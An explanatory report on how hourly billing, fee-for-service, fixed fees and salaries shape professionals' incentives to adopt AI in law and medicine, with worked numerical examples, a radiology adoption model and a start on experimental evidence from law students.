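# How professional pricing affects the pace of AI adoption

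## How professionals charge and where price follows time

Lawyers, doctors, accountants and consultants mostly sell trained people's time, and many charge by the hour or by the service. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does parts of their work much faster. Suppose a lawyer used to take ten hours to review a supply contract, for which the firm charged the client $500 an hour, or $5,000. With an AI tool that marks unusual clauses and drafts comments on them, the lawyer finishes in four hours. If the firm still bills at the same hourly rate, it receives only $2,000 and must also pay for the tool. Scholars and practitioners disagree about whether such pricing slows AI adoption, steers professionals towards some tools and away from others, or matters little compared with other factors in the decision.

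The figures in that example are invented but plausible. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) uses a similar example, in which the time needed for a legal brief falls from ten hours to five or fewer. Robert Couture interviewed managers and partners at ten of the hundred highest-grossing US law firms for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models*. Couture describes a system that cut the time an associate spent responding to a complaint in high-volume litigation from 16 hours to three or four minutes. That figure is a firm's own account of one very favourable task, so it does not represent an average.

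### What the payer pays for

Under hourly billing, the fee equals recorded hours multiplied by an agreed rate. Under fee-for-service, the usual method in American medicine, an insurer or patient pays a set amount for each visit, test or procedure. A fixed fee is one price for a defined piece of work, which the client and professional agree on before the work starts. With a contingency fee, common in injury claims, the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client wins and nothing if the client loses. Under capitation, a doctor or clinic receives a fixed payment per patient per period, however much care the patient needs. A salary pays the professional for a period of employment, whatever the employer charges its clients.

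Input-based pricing means charging for what goes into the work, chiefly professional time, and hourly billing is the clearest example. Output-based pricing means charging for a finished piece of work or a result, however long it took, as with a contingency fee. Fixed fees are output-based in principle, but many still depend on time in practice. Auditors and consultants often quote a fixed price based on an estimate of staff hours. Lawyers call any fee not based purely on hours an "alternative fee arrangement", including capped fees, where the client pays by the hour up to a limit.

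A flat legal fee may still depend on hours. In *CounselLink's Kris Satkunas on Rising Legal Spend, Law Firm Rates* (2026), a Geek in Review podcast interview, the billing analyst Kristina Satkunas complains that companies' chief lawyers agree to a flat fee and then ask for a "shadow bill" showing the hours. Perlin (2025), in *How the Billable Hour Can Survive Generative AI*, cites two consultants who say such clients pay whichever figure is lower. A fixed fee on those terms is an hourly bill capped at the agreed amount, and if AI cuts the hours, the client will see it.

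A firm may be paid by one method and its professionals by another. Perlin points out that hourly billing is how law firms are paid. Associates (junior lawyers who are not partners) draw a salary, and the firm uses their recorded hours to judge performance. Medicine has moved in the same direction. In *Alternative Payment and Delivery Models*, an American Medical Association study, Hardiman reports that 57.5% of US doctors were employees in 2024, up from 43.0% in 2014. So the people who decide whether to buy an AI tool may face quite different incentives from the people who would use it.

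### Hourly billing in law

In an hourly engagement, the client first agrees to a rate for each lawyer. The lawyers log their time on each task, often in tenths of an hour, and the firm turns the log into an invoice. The client disputes some of the invoice, and the firm writes part of it off. The firm pays salaries, rent and technology out of what remains, and the partners divide the rest. A firm's realisation rate is the share of the value of its recorded work that it collects. Across the firms that Thomson Reuters tracks, this rate was 90.3% in 2025, measured against negotiated rates.

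For most of American history, according to Perlin, lawyers did not bill by the hour. Colonial legislatures set fees for particular tasks. Later lawyers used fixed and contingent fees, or looked over the file at the end of the year and sent a bill for "Professional Services Rendered". Reginald Heber Smith introduced systematic timekeeping at the Boston Legal Aid Society in 1913, but he did it to measure the office's efficiency, not to bill clients. In the 1930s and 1940s state bars began to adopt schedules of minimum fees. The schedules were nominally voluntary, but many bars disciplined lawyers who charged less.

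Lawyers' incomes were still disappointing. In a pamphlet called *The 1958 Lawyer and His 1938 Dollar*, a committee of the American Bar Association urged lawyers to charge for their time and to base their rates on 1,300 fee-earning hours a year. Antitrust law finally removed the obstacle to hourly billing. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court held that minimum-fee schedules amounted to price fixing, and two years later it allowed lawyers to advertise. By the 1980s, hourly billing was dominant in firms of every size.

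Clients also had reasons to accept hourly billing. The quality of legal work is hard for an outsider to judge, sometimes even after the case is over, but a client can at least see who worked on a brief, for how long and at what rate, and can object. The length of a job is also hard to predict, since a lawsuit depends on what the other side does. A firm that charges a fixed price carries the risk of an overrun and will want to be paid for it, while hourly billing leaves that risk with the client. Perlin notes that small firms especially value this protection because they are less able to absorb a job that runs long. Critics have argued for decades that hourly billing rewards slowness, and Perlin does not deny it.

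AI and better records affect these two reasons unequally. It is becoming easier to predict how long a job will take. In an interview for *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs* (Maloney, 2026), the consultant Blane Prescott says accounting systems now give firms good enough data on similar past matters to estimate a price accurately. But none of the ten firms Couture interviewed thought its ability to define and price a job was mature. Quality is still hard to judge, and a client who suspects that software did most of the work may want to inspect the hours more closely than before.

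Most legal work is billed by the hour, though estimates of the share vary with the source and the measure. Thomson Reuters reports that 90% of legal spending is at standard hourly rates, based on data from Legal Tracker, its billing system for corporate legal departments. LexisNexis CounselLink's *2026 Trends Report* (2026), which uses a competing system's invoices for work done in 2025, gives a similar picture, with alternative fees averaging 8.3% overall, 27% in employment matters and 22% in intellectual property. Law firms report a larger share for alternative fees. In the survey that Maloney describes, the 200 highest-grossing US firms took an average of 16.4% of their revenue from such fees in fiscal 2025, and the median firm took 14.7%. The average was 14.6% in fiscal 2018, so it rose by less than two percentage points in seven years.

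CounselLink's breakdown counts matters billed to its corporate customers, while the law-firm survey measures revenue as reported by the firms, and a few firms pull its average up (Chapman and Cutler is at 55%, DLA Piper at 40.9%). Both count capped fees and other partly hourly deals as alternatives, so they overstate how much work is priced independently of time. Both also cover only large companies and the firms they hire, so they offer little evidence about high-street lawyers who draw up wills for a flat fee.

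The balance between fixed fees and hourly billing can be very different outside the United States. In the UK and Ireland, 53% of matters are billed at fixed or flat fees and 32% by the hour, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026). These figures count a house purchase and a merger equally, so they are not directly comparable with the American figures, which are shares of spending. They do show that lawyers can do much of their ordinary work without billing by the hour.

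### Fee-for-service and the making of a Medicare fee

Medical practices charge mainly by fee-for-service. Doctors who answered the survey that Hardiman analyses attributed 67.7% of their practices' revenue to it in 2024, down from 71.9% in 2014. Only 20.3% worked in practices that received any capitation. The exact share of fee-for-service is hard to state because these figures are doctors' best estimates, and each year more doctors are employees who do not know how their practice gets paid.

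The *2025 Measurement Effort* from AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, reports that 55.1% of US health payments in 2024 were fee-for-service or similar traditional payments, with or without a quality adjustment. The other 44.9% were made under alternative payment models, which hold doctors and hospitals to cost and quality targets. The alternative share was highest in Medicare Advantage (60.0%), the private plans that people can choose in place of ordinary Medicare, and lowest in commercial insurance (38.9%).

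Both figures cover a mix of payment methods. AHIP's *2025 APM Methodology Report* (2026) classifies some capitation, and hospital stays paid at a set rate per diagnosis, as traditional payment. Much of the alternative group is still based on fees. The doctor bills for each service, and the insurer later compares total spending with a target and shares out the difference. Population-based payment, the part of the alternative group closest to capitation, accounted for only about one dollar in seven.

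Fee-for-service is a hybrid of fixed and time-based pricing. Doctors currently earn the same fee for a given procedure whether it takes them twenty minutes or forty. But Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, set that fee using estimates of the doctor's time, and it can revise those estimates. Many private insurers peg their fees to Medicare's. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) sets out the calculation as follows.

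1. Every service has a billing code, and Medicare gives each code a number of points called relative value units (RVUs) under three headings. Work units stand for the doctor's time, skill and effort, and usually make up the largest part. Practice expense units cover staff, equipment and rent. Malpractice units cover liability insurance.
2. Medicare multiplies each of the three numbers by a local index, because rents and wages differ from place to place.
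3. It adds the results and multiplies the sum by the conversion factor, a dollar amount that it updates every year.

In one line:

Fee = [(work RVU × work index) + (practice expense RVU × expense index) + (malpractice RVU × malpractice index)] × conversion factor

As an illustration in round numbers, a service has 1.5 work units, 1.3 practice expense units and 0.1 malpractice units, the three indices for the town are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.7, and the conversion factor is $33. The adjusted units are 1.50, 1.43 and 0.07, which add up to 3.00, so the fee is $99. If software lets the doctor do the job in two-thirds of the time, the fee stays at $99 because none of the numbers in the formula change. Some years later, Medicare reviews the service. The work units rest largely on surveys in which doctors estimate how long a service takes and how demanding it is, and a committee of the American Medical Association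 uses those surveys to recommend values. If the new estimate lowers the work units to 1.2, the total falls to 2.70 and the fee to $89.10.

Some billing codes depend on time, which puts doctors who use them in a position much closer to that of lawyers. Psychotherapists choose among codes for sessions of about 30, 45 and 60 minutes. Anaesthetists bill a base number of units for the operation plus one unit for every fifteen minutes. For an ordinary office visit, doctors may choose the billing level by either the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time they spent on the patient that day, including writing notes. A doctor who bills by time and finishes sooner may have to use a lower-paid code for that visit. The price of an untimed service, such as a colonoscopy or the reading of a scan, doesn't change until the code is revalued, though Medicare has recently begun to trim payments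 for untimed services on the assumption that doctors get faster at them.

Because of this delay, the same fee schedule can raise opposite concerns. The GW Regulatory Studies Center fears that a tool that saves doctors time would justify a lower fee, which would discourage them from using it. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop of health-system, insurance and technology leaders, warns that unless fees fall in step with the time per visit, doctors will see more patients at the old price and total spending will rise. PHTI's concern fits the years before Medicare revalues a service, while the Center's fits the years after, or earlier if doctors expect the revaluation.

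### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The claim that pricing "holds back AI" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Adoption means that a firm or person uses AI at all. It is the easiest measure of AI use to survey, but the least informative. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of doctors used AI in some capacity. That figure could include a doctor who asked a chatbot about a drug interaction once last month.

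Intensity of use is how much of their work people do with the tool. The firm in the contract example could buy a licence for every lawyer, and they might still use the tool mainly on fixed-fee jobs. Adoption would then be complete, but hourly pricing would still be suppressing most of the use.

Pricing may also affect which kind of AI professionals adopt. Assistive AI helps with work that a professional still performs and bills, while autonomous AI replaces that work. In PHTI's example of high blood pressure, an assistive system monitors readings between visits and drafts a dose change for the clinician to approve. An autonomous system sends the change to the patient with little clinical involvement, so there may be no visit to bill. Assistive tools also differ in whether they shorten unpaid paperwork or a billable task. In the same American Medical Association survey, six of the ten most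 common uses were administrative.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches the client as a lower price. Suppose each hour of contract review costs a firm $200 in pay and overheads, and the firm saves six hours, or $1,200. If it charges a fixed $5,000 before and after, pass-through is zero. If it lowers the fixed fee to $4,400, pass-through is one half. If it bills by the hour at an unchanged $500, the client's bill falls by $3,000, which is more than the firm saved. To keep charging $5,000 for the four hours that remain, the firm would have to raise its hourly rate to $1,250. Thomson Reuters doubts that clients are ready to pay $2,000 an hour for an associate, even one who does ten hours' work in that hour.

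Time saved can also benefit the client without lowering the price. Nine of the ten firms interviewed by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession expected lawyers to put the freed time into analysis and strategy, with total hours staying about the same or rising. In that case none of the saving is passed on in the price, though the client may get better advice. Clients may not be able to tell, since most corporate clients do not know whether or how their outside firms use generative AI, according to Thomson Reuters.

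## What incentive models predict when AI saves time

### One matter and two kinds of fee

A law firm takes on a matter that needs 20 hours of work at $400 an hour, or $8,000. An AI tool cuts the work to 12 hours and costs the firm $200 to use on that matter. The lawyers are on salary, so the firm pays them the same whether or not they fill the eight saved hours with other work.

Under hourly billing, the client's bill falls to $4,800. If the eight hours stay idle, the firm loses $3,200 in fees and $200 on the tool, or $3,400 in total. If it sells all eight hours to other clients at the same rate, it earns back the $3,200 and loses only the $200. Under a fixed fee of $8,000, the firm loses $200 if the hours stay idle. If it resells all eight, it earns another $3,200 and comes out $3,000 ahead.

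| Fee | Freed hours | Firm | Client | Firm and client together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Idle | −$3,400 | +$3,200 | −$200 |
| Hourly | All rebilled | −$200 | +$3,200 | +$3,000 |
| Fixed | Idle | −$200 | $0 | −$200 |
| Fixed | All rebilled | +$3,000 | $0 | +$3,000 |

The last column is the same for both kinds of fee. The tool is worth its cost if the lawyers spend the freed time on other paid work, and the type of fee only determines who gets the $3,200. But the firm decides whether to use the tool, and under hourly billing it pays for the tool while the client gets the whole saving. Even a firm with plenty of other work therefore has no direct financial reason to use AI on this matter.

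The same calculation works for any matter. Let r be the hourly rate, s the hours saved, f the share of those hours that the firm refills with other paid work, and c the cost of the tool. One more quantity is needed, because firms don't collect everything they record: w is the share of the saved hours that would have gone uncollected anyway. Then:

Gain under hourly billing = rs(f − (1 − w)) − c

Gain under a fixed fee = rsf − c

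With w at zero, these give the figures in the table. The difference between them is rs(1 − w), which does not depend on f. A busy firm does better than an idle one under either fee, but the gap between the fees is the same for both firms. To break even on this matter, a firm with a fixed fee has to resell half an hour of the eight saved, while a firm that bills by the hour would have to resell eight and a half hours, which is more than it saved.

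The hourly firm does better if clients would not have paid for some of the saved time. If a quarter of the eight hours would have gone uncollected, the firm loses $2,600 when the saved hours stay idle, and gains once it refills more than 81% of them. This assumes that it collects the new hours in full. If it writes off the same share of the new work as of the old, it gains nothing by replacing one with the other. A realisation rate of about 90% puts w at only about 0.1 for the average hour, which helps the firm little. To make much difference, the saved hours have to be ones that clients are unusually reluctant to pay for.

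Perlin points out that clients regularly refuse to pay, or to pay in full, for routine tasks, and that partners spend a great deal of unbilled time preparing and arguing about bills. For time that nobody pays for, w is 1 and the two formulas are identical. We should therefore expect firms that bill by the hour to welcome AI for administration, pitches and work they would have written off, and to be less keen to use it for research and drafting that clients pay for without complaint.

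When a firm bills more of the time it records, it loses more revenue for each hour that AI removes. In *AI Efficiency vs. the Billable Hour*, Dawson (2026) describes billing data from more than 60,000 solo, small and medium-sized firms in the first half of 2026. Revenue per firm grew by 5% to 8% while most firms' rates stayed flat, largely because the firms billed more of the time they had already recorded. Dawson is the chief legal officer of 8am, the software company that published the data. If the pattern is right, w is shrinking, and these firms now lose more from each hour that AI removes.

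One of two important simplifications here is that pay is fixed. Over a year or two, a firm can respond to idle hours by hiring fewer people. If it avoids $200 in pay and overheads for each idle hour, it saves $1,600 on this matter. The hourly firm then loses $1,800 instead of $3,400, and the fixed-fee firm gains $1,400 instead of losing $200, so the gap between them is still $3,200.

The other is that the firm can keep earning $8,000 for the matter without AI. If a rival will handle it for $4,800, a firm that refuses to use AI may lose the client and the whole $8,000. In that case, refusing AI doesn't avoid the $3,400 loss.

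### Higher rates and new work

A firm that wants to recover its $8,000 cannot bill the original 20 hours. Dawson explains that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 bars lawyers from charging for hours they did not work, even if the task would have taken that long without AI. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026), Norton Rose Fulbright officials said that on hourly matters they bill the hours worked and the saving goes to the client.

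The firm could raise its rate. To earn $8,000 from 12 hours, it would have to charge about $667 an hour, 67% more than before, or $683 to also recover the cost of the tool. In general, if a matter used to take H hours and AI saves s of them, the rate has to rise by s/(H − s). The required increase grows faster than the saving. It is 11% when a tool saves a tenth of the time and 100% when it saves half.

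Perlin thinks hourly billing can survive AI's time savings. Perlin describes a firm's income as hours worked times the rate, minus the reductions it grants to clients and its expenses. AI may improve the last three terms, and hours may not fall much. Perlin presents the survival of hourly billing as a possible outcome, and argues that the widespread assumption that AI would end it considered only the hours.

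Several of the reasons to expect that hours won't fall much are also reasons to think s is small. Earlier software has already automated much routine work. Lawyers usually adapt old contracts and filings, so an AI first draft saves less time than it seems to. They must also check what AI produces, and clients may come to expect more polished work. Some tasks, such as attending a seven-hour deposition, take as long as they did before.

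If these points are right, hourly billing is safe and gives lawyers little reason to resist AI, but only because AI isn't saving them much time. They don't apply to a firm whose 20-hour matter now takes 12. Most also get weaker as the tools take on longer pieces of work, and in 2025 Perlin already mentions AI agents that carry out a whole chain of legal tasks.

Perlin's argument about new work is stronger. When something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total spending rises, as William Stanley Jevons observed of coal in 1865. This happened in law when electronic tools made it faster to search a company's documents for evidence, and lawyers ended up reviewing far more of them. Perlin also cites an estimate that people go without a lawyer in 77% of the matters that could use one.

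In the worked example, the price of the matter falls by 40%. To keep the same lawyers busy for 20 hours, the firm needs 1.67 matters instead of one, so the price cut has to bring in 67% more matters. Fees are then back at $8,000, but the firm has also paid for the tool. It is better off only if the number of matters grows by more than 67% and it can profitably hire more lawyers, or if it takes clients from competitors, which firms can't all do at once.

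A firm also can't rely on both remedies for the same matter. At $667 an hour the client still pays $8,000, so there is no reason to expect more matters. Perlin's case for rising rates relies on clients whose demand hardly responds to price, such as a company fighting off a takeover, while the case for new work needs clients whose demand responds a great deal, such as a family that currently does without a lawyer.

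Perlin suggests that clients might accept higher rates because the legal market is not very competitive, some clients take a high price as a sign of quality, and pay in slow-changing professions tends to follow pay elsewhere. The most direct argument starts with a partner who charges $650 an hour for everything, from negotiating a contract that could decide a company's future to minor administration. If AI takes over the administration, the remaining hours are worth more to the client, and the partner can reasonably charge more for them. On this view, clients care about the final bill, so one who was content to pay for 20 hours at $400 should be equally content with 12 hours at $667.

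Recent rate increases are large by historical standards but far below 67%. Thomson Reuters found that the average law firm's rates rose by 7.3% in 2025, which makes up for a saving of about 7% of the hours, or 1.4 hours out of 20. According to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), the hundred highest-grossing US firms raised rates by 9.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The top firms raised them by more than 12%, which would make up for a saving of about 11%. At 7.3% a year, a rate of $400 would take a little over seven years to reach $667. Some of these increases would have happened without AI, and part of the money goes on pay, so these figures overstate how much the increases make up for the hours AI saves.

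The comparison weakens Perlin's argument less when applied to a whole firm, because AI may save 40% of the time on one matter and none on the next. A firm whose total hours fell by 5% could recover the lost fees with one year's ordinary rate increase. Hours have not fallen so far. The Thomson Reuters Institute reports that demand, measured in billable hours, grew by 2.7% in that quarter. AI would seriously threaten hourly billing only if it saved a large share of the time on most of a firm's work.

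It is unclear whether clients will pay higher hourly rates for work done with AI. Thomson Reuters calls the idea "a compelling theory awaiting market validation" and finds that firm leaders are more worried about justifying their current rates. A commentary on the legal news site Above the Law objects that associates probably did most of the work that AI removes, and that partners should already have been spending their remaining hours on strategic work.

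To illustrate the objection, suppose the $8,000 covered 15 associate hours at $300 and five partner hours at $700. If AI removes eight of the associate hours, the bill falls to $5,600 and the average rate rises from $400 to $467, although nobody has raised their rate. But the client was already paying $700 an hour for the partner's judgement, and the partner would have to charge $1,180 to bring the bill back to $8,000. Perlin's partner, who does both kinds of work at one rate, has a better case for an increase, and probably resembles a lawyer in a small practice more than one in a large firm with many associates.

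Raising a single hourly rate to recover a loss that arises only on certain tasks also raises the price of tasks that AI hasn't changed. The seven-hour deposition, for example, costs the client $2,800 at $400 an hour and about $4,670 at $667. A firm could charge different rates for different tasks, but if it has to work out which rate gives the right total for each, it is more or less setting fixed prices.

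Rapoport and Tiano (2025), in *Fighting the Hypothetical*, conclude from interviews with law firm leaders that AI will force firms to move from charging for time to charging for value. The arithmetic partly supports them, but changing the fee helps most when the firm has other work to do. If the firm can resell half of the freed hours, any fixed fee between $6,600 and $8,000 leaves both firm and client better off than before AI. If it can resell them all, the range widens to between $5,000 and $8,000. But if the hours stay idle and salaries are fixed, no such fee exists, because the tool has added $200 in costs and saved no money. Baker McKenzie appears to be counting on having more work to do. Speck (2026), in *WSJ: Baker McKenzie Looks to Abandon the Billable Hour as Default*, reports that the firm has begun to charge by value and expects to use the time saved to increase the speed and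 volume of its work.

### A clinic that earns $100 a visit

A clinic on fee-for-service is in much the same position as a law firm with a fixed fee, as long as the tool shortens visits and does not replace them. Suppose the clinic earns $100 a visit and each visit takes 20 minutes. In an eight-hour day the doctor sees 24 patients and the clinic takes in $2,400. If AI cuts the visit to 16 minutes, the doctor can see 30 patients and the clinic can take in $3,000. The clinic gains $600 a day before paying for the tool if six more patients want to come. If they don't, the doctor goes home about an hour and a half early and the clinic earns what it did before, minus the cost of the tool.

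The insurer can revalue the visit, so the $100 fee may not last. If the insurer cuts it to $80, the doctor sees 30 patients a day, six more than before, for the same $2,400. Until then, the clinic has a reason not to disclose how much time it saves.

Other tools make some visits unnecessary, for example by adjusting a patient's blood pressure medicine automatically. If such a tool replaces six of the 24 visits, the clinic loses $600 a day unless it can fill the gaps or someone pays it for the automated service. The tool saves two hours of the doctor's time, more than the 96 minutes saved by shorter visits, but even with every gap filled, the clinic earns only what it did before. Fee-for-service can therefore make a clinic lose money by removing a paid service, even though it rewards saving time within one.

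### From support to opposition as AI improves

The same product may do both at different stages of its development. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) presents a model in which doctors favour an AI system while it is moderately capable and turn against it as it gets better. Its running example is reading X-rays, where a "review" is a radiologist's paid interpretation and written report, and the "providers" are the radiologists and the practices that bill for them.

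The providers' gain for each case in which AI is used is

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

Here q is the AI's capability, and a value of zero means it can handle a task of average difficulty. B(q) is the money providers save because AI helps with parts of the job, such as preparing images or taking measurements. x(q) is the number of paid reviews AI replaces per case. θ (theta) is the profit on a review, which is the fee minus the value of the radiologist's time. Providers support AI when s is positive and oppose it when s is negative.

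The result depends on savings coming before lost reviews as AI improves. AI can help with a report while it still makes mistakes, because the radiologist will catch them, but it can replace the report only when it is reliable enough to work unchecked. Fooken and colleagues therefore assume that the extra saving per additional replaced review, the ratio of the rates of increase of B and x, starts above θ, falls steadily as AI improves, and ends below θ. Better AI makes providers better off until the ratio falls below θ, after which each improvement takes away more review income than it adds in savings.

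They also assume that fees stay fixed as AI improves, that everyone knows how capable it is, and that providers cannot keep billing for conventional care in cases the payer has switched to AI. In the main version, providers keep the savings even after AI has replaced the report, as a practice that owned the AI service might.

For a numerical example, they let the difficulty of reports follow a bell curve. AI can help with a report once its capability q reaches the report's difficulty, which saves b. It can replace the report once q exceeds the difficulty by a further margin δ (delta), and as q grows, the number of reviews it replaces per case approaches e. If Φ(q) is the share of reports with difficulty below q, then B(q) = bΦ(q) and x(q) = eΦ(q − δ). They set b = 1/4, e = 1, δ = 1 and θ = 1/2, in units where the fee for one review is 1.

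| Capability q | Savings B(q) | Reviews replaced x(q) | Profit lost θx(q) | Provider gain s(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.18 |

At a fee of $100 per report, providers gain about $5 a case at q = 0 but lose about $4 at q = 1 and $18 at q = 2. The gain is greatest just below q = 0 and falls to zero at about q = 0.69. By q = 2, the savings have nearly stopped growing because AI already helps with almost every report, but the number it takes over entirely is still rising.

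Providers oppose AI only if θe is greater than b, that is, if the profit on all the reviews that AI could eventually replace exceeds the most it could save. If b were 0.6 in this example, providers would support AI at every level of capability. A tool that takes measurements saves time without replacing the report, so providers support it for longer than one that clears normal X-rays by itself. Provider influence therefore favours the adoption of assistive AI, even where an autonomous system would be worth just as much to patients.

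In this model, a payer such as Medicare, rather than the individual radiologist, decides in what share of cases to cover AI. It gives weight both to patients and to an organised provider group that lobbies or advises it. With Fooken and colleagues' illustrative parameters, the share of cases that would be best for patients rises from 45% at q = 0 to 48% at q = 1 and 52% at q = 2, while the share the payer chooses falls from 48% to 46% and then 40%. At q = 0 there is slightly too much AI, because providers profit from it. At q = 1 and q = 2 there is too little, and over this range its use declines as it gets better. The percentages come from invented parameters, but the widening gap follows from the model's assumptions.

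The gap may not widen if harder cases need more capable AI, a variation that Fooken and colleagues also examine. As AI improves, the payer may extend it to more difficult cases, where it still mostly assists providers. Providers then have less to lose on the newest cases than on the easy ones.

### Reviews that patients would not buy

So far, someone the providers can't influence has decided how many AI-read cases still need a radiologist's report. If the payer also makes that decision, under the same lobbying, it requires more reports than is best for patients. The excess is θ/(λc), where λ is the weight the payer gives to patients and c measures how quickly patients lose out as the number of reports moves away from the best level. In the example, the excess is one-sixth of a report per case. At q = 2, reports on about 16% of AI-read cases would be best for patients, but the payer requires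 them on about 33%.

The extra reviews compensate providers for the income they lose to AI. They can be cheaper than direct compensation because an unnecessary review usually has some medical value. With a $100 fee, they bring providers about $8.30 per case that uses AI and cost patients about $5.60. They also keep providers' support for longer, which moves the point at which the payer starts to adopt too little AI from q = 0.69 to about 1.01. But patients pay for the extra reports in every case, and in the illustration patients do worse at every level of capability than they would if an independent body had set the review rule.

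A rule that every AI reading needs a doctor's signature is therefore hard to interpret, because it may protect patients from errors and it may also protect doctors' fees. In 2020 the main American radiology bodies told the Food and Drug Administration that they supported assistive AI but opposed autonomous interpretation without a physician's confirmation, even for normal scans. Their position fits the model, but it also fits the reason they gave, that AI's performance is uncertain and varies between hospitals. Fooken and colleagues say they are not attributing motives, and they have no data to separate the two explanations.

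A fixed payment per case reverses the incentive. An extra review brings in no fee but still takes the radiologist's time, so θ is negative and every review that AI replaces saves the provider money. If AI replaces the same number of reviews and the time for each is valued at half the old fee, the loss of 0.18 at q = 2 becomes a gain of about 0.66. Providers therefore support AI however capable it gets. The risk is that they will press for too few reviews, a form of the familiar concern that doctors on fixed payments will skimp on care.

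Salaries also remove the problem. Fooken and colleagues mention Danish public hospitals, which pay doctors for their hours rather than their output. Researchers there have evaluated autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays as a way to reduce radiologists' workload. A salaried radiologist who no longer reads those X-rays loses no fee. A doctor also loses little if an autonomous system mainly reaches people who would otherwise have gone untested, which may be the case with AI screening for diabetic eye disease.

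The model makes testable predictions. If the AI is equally good, doctors paid per review should oppose autonomous systems more than doctors paid a salary or a fixed amount per case. Where provider organisations have more influence over the payer, the number of required reviews should exceed what patients need by a wider margin. The history of mammography software, which kept the radiologist's paid reading in place, is relevant to the preference for assistive tools that the model predicts.

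### Who gains inside the organisation

Fooken and colleagues treat the radiologists and the practice that bills for them as one party, but they are often separate. If a hospital or another company keeps the income from cases that AI handles alone, the radiologists lose that review work and get nothing in return. In the numerical example, they then start to oppose AI at about q = 0.07 instead of 0.69, almost as soon as it can handle an average task. Fee-for-service may therefore lead a hospital to favor AI while its radiologists oppose it.

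Law firms have a similar division, with equity partners owning the firm and sharing its profits. Perlin describes an associate who costs the firm $200,000 a year in salary and benefits and brings in $400,000 in fees, which leaves $200,000 for other expenses and the partners. If AI removes a fifth of that associate's billed hours and nothing replaces them, fees fall to $320,000 and the surplus to $120,000. The partners bear the whole loss because the associate's salary stays the same. Under fixed fees, the firm would still collect $400,000 and could do the work with fewer associates.

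Some partners see it differently, because firms divide profits by formulas that reward bringing in clients and revenue and, to a lesser extent, hours. A partner whose share depends on keeping a particular client may be happy to send a smaller bill. A lawyer who practises alone may also mind idle hours less. Perlin suggests that some lawyers would accept a lower income to work less, though in the worked example a sole practitioner would give up $3,400 for eight free hours.

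Associates' salaries don't depend on the firm's revenue from week to week, but their bonuses often depend on recorded hours. Above the Law's *How Many Hours Is Your Soul Worth?* (2026) reports that in Bloomberg Law's *Workload & Hours Survey 2026*, which covered 1,400 attorneys, 92% of respondents said that missing their hours target means a lower bonus or none. An associate with a target of 1,900 hours reaches it with 95 matters of 20 hours each. If AI cuts each matter to 12 hours, the associate needs about 158. This holds whether the client pays by the hour or a fixed fee, so a firm can change how it charges and still leave its associates with a reason to work slowly.

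Most attorneys in the survey reported in Law360's *Lawyers Don't Expect AI To Lower Billing Targets* were sceptical that AI would change their billing targets. In a survey of major law firms by BigHand, which sells software to the profession, 64% reported a fall in billable hours and 99% had raised their attorneys' targets. AI may not have caused the fall, but higher targets make it harder for associates to replace any billable hours they lose to AI. However, 46% of firms in the same survey had introduced rewards or penalties to reduce write-downs, which gives lawyers a reason to use AI on work that clients won't pay for.

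Some law firms have introduced incentives to learn and use AI. Ropes & Gray encourages first-year associates to spend about a fifth of their billable time, roughly 400 hours of a reported 1,900-hour target, experimenting and training with AI (Legal Cheek, 2025, *Ropes & Gray encourages junior lawyers to spend 20% of billable time*). Simmons & Simmons has a bonus scheme for "meaningful" use of generative AI (Cox, 2026, *Simmons brings in new bonus scheme to reward 'meaningful' use*). Latham & Watkins has set aside $1 million for associates who lead or contribute to AI projects in 2027 (Robert, 2026, *Latham & Watkins devotes $1M to AI program for associates*). Under these schemes, associates give up less when they learn the tools or work on an AI project. But unless the firm also credits the hours that AI removes from client work, an associate who finishes a 20-hour job in 12 hours still has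 eight fewer hours to count toward the billable target.

Staff on a plain salary, without an hours target, can only gain from working faster, at least until someone notices, and they may keep the saved time for themselves. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how workers use generative AI, describes employees who hide their time savings from managers but share their methods with colleagues. One finished a piece of work in 16 minutes and did not tell the employer. That worker's firm cannot tell the freed time from time spent working, so it has no reason to fill it with other paid work. The study also describes consultants who hide from their clients the time they save on fixed-price work.

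## Experiments and field studies of the time AI saves

Whether a fee discourages AI use depends a good deal on how many hours AI saves. Researchers have measured the time saved by law students, doctors, accountants and programmers. The savings range from a few seconds on a medical note to perhaps half the time on a legal memo, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how often people used the tool.

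### Law students with and without AI

The randomised evidence for law comes from students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students realistic legal tasks, had them use GPT-4 for a randomly chosen half of the work, timed them and graded the results blind. GPT-4 consistently made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and unevenly.

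*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview model reasons through a problem before it answers, while Vincent AI, a legal product, retrieves legal sources and grounds its answers in them. The researchers asked 127 students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota to complete six tasks, including a client email, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations, so a strong student could not skew the results towards one tool (Michigan Law, 2025).

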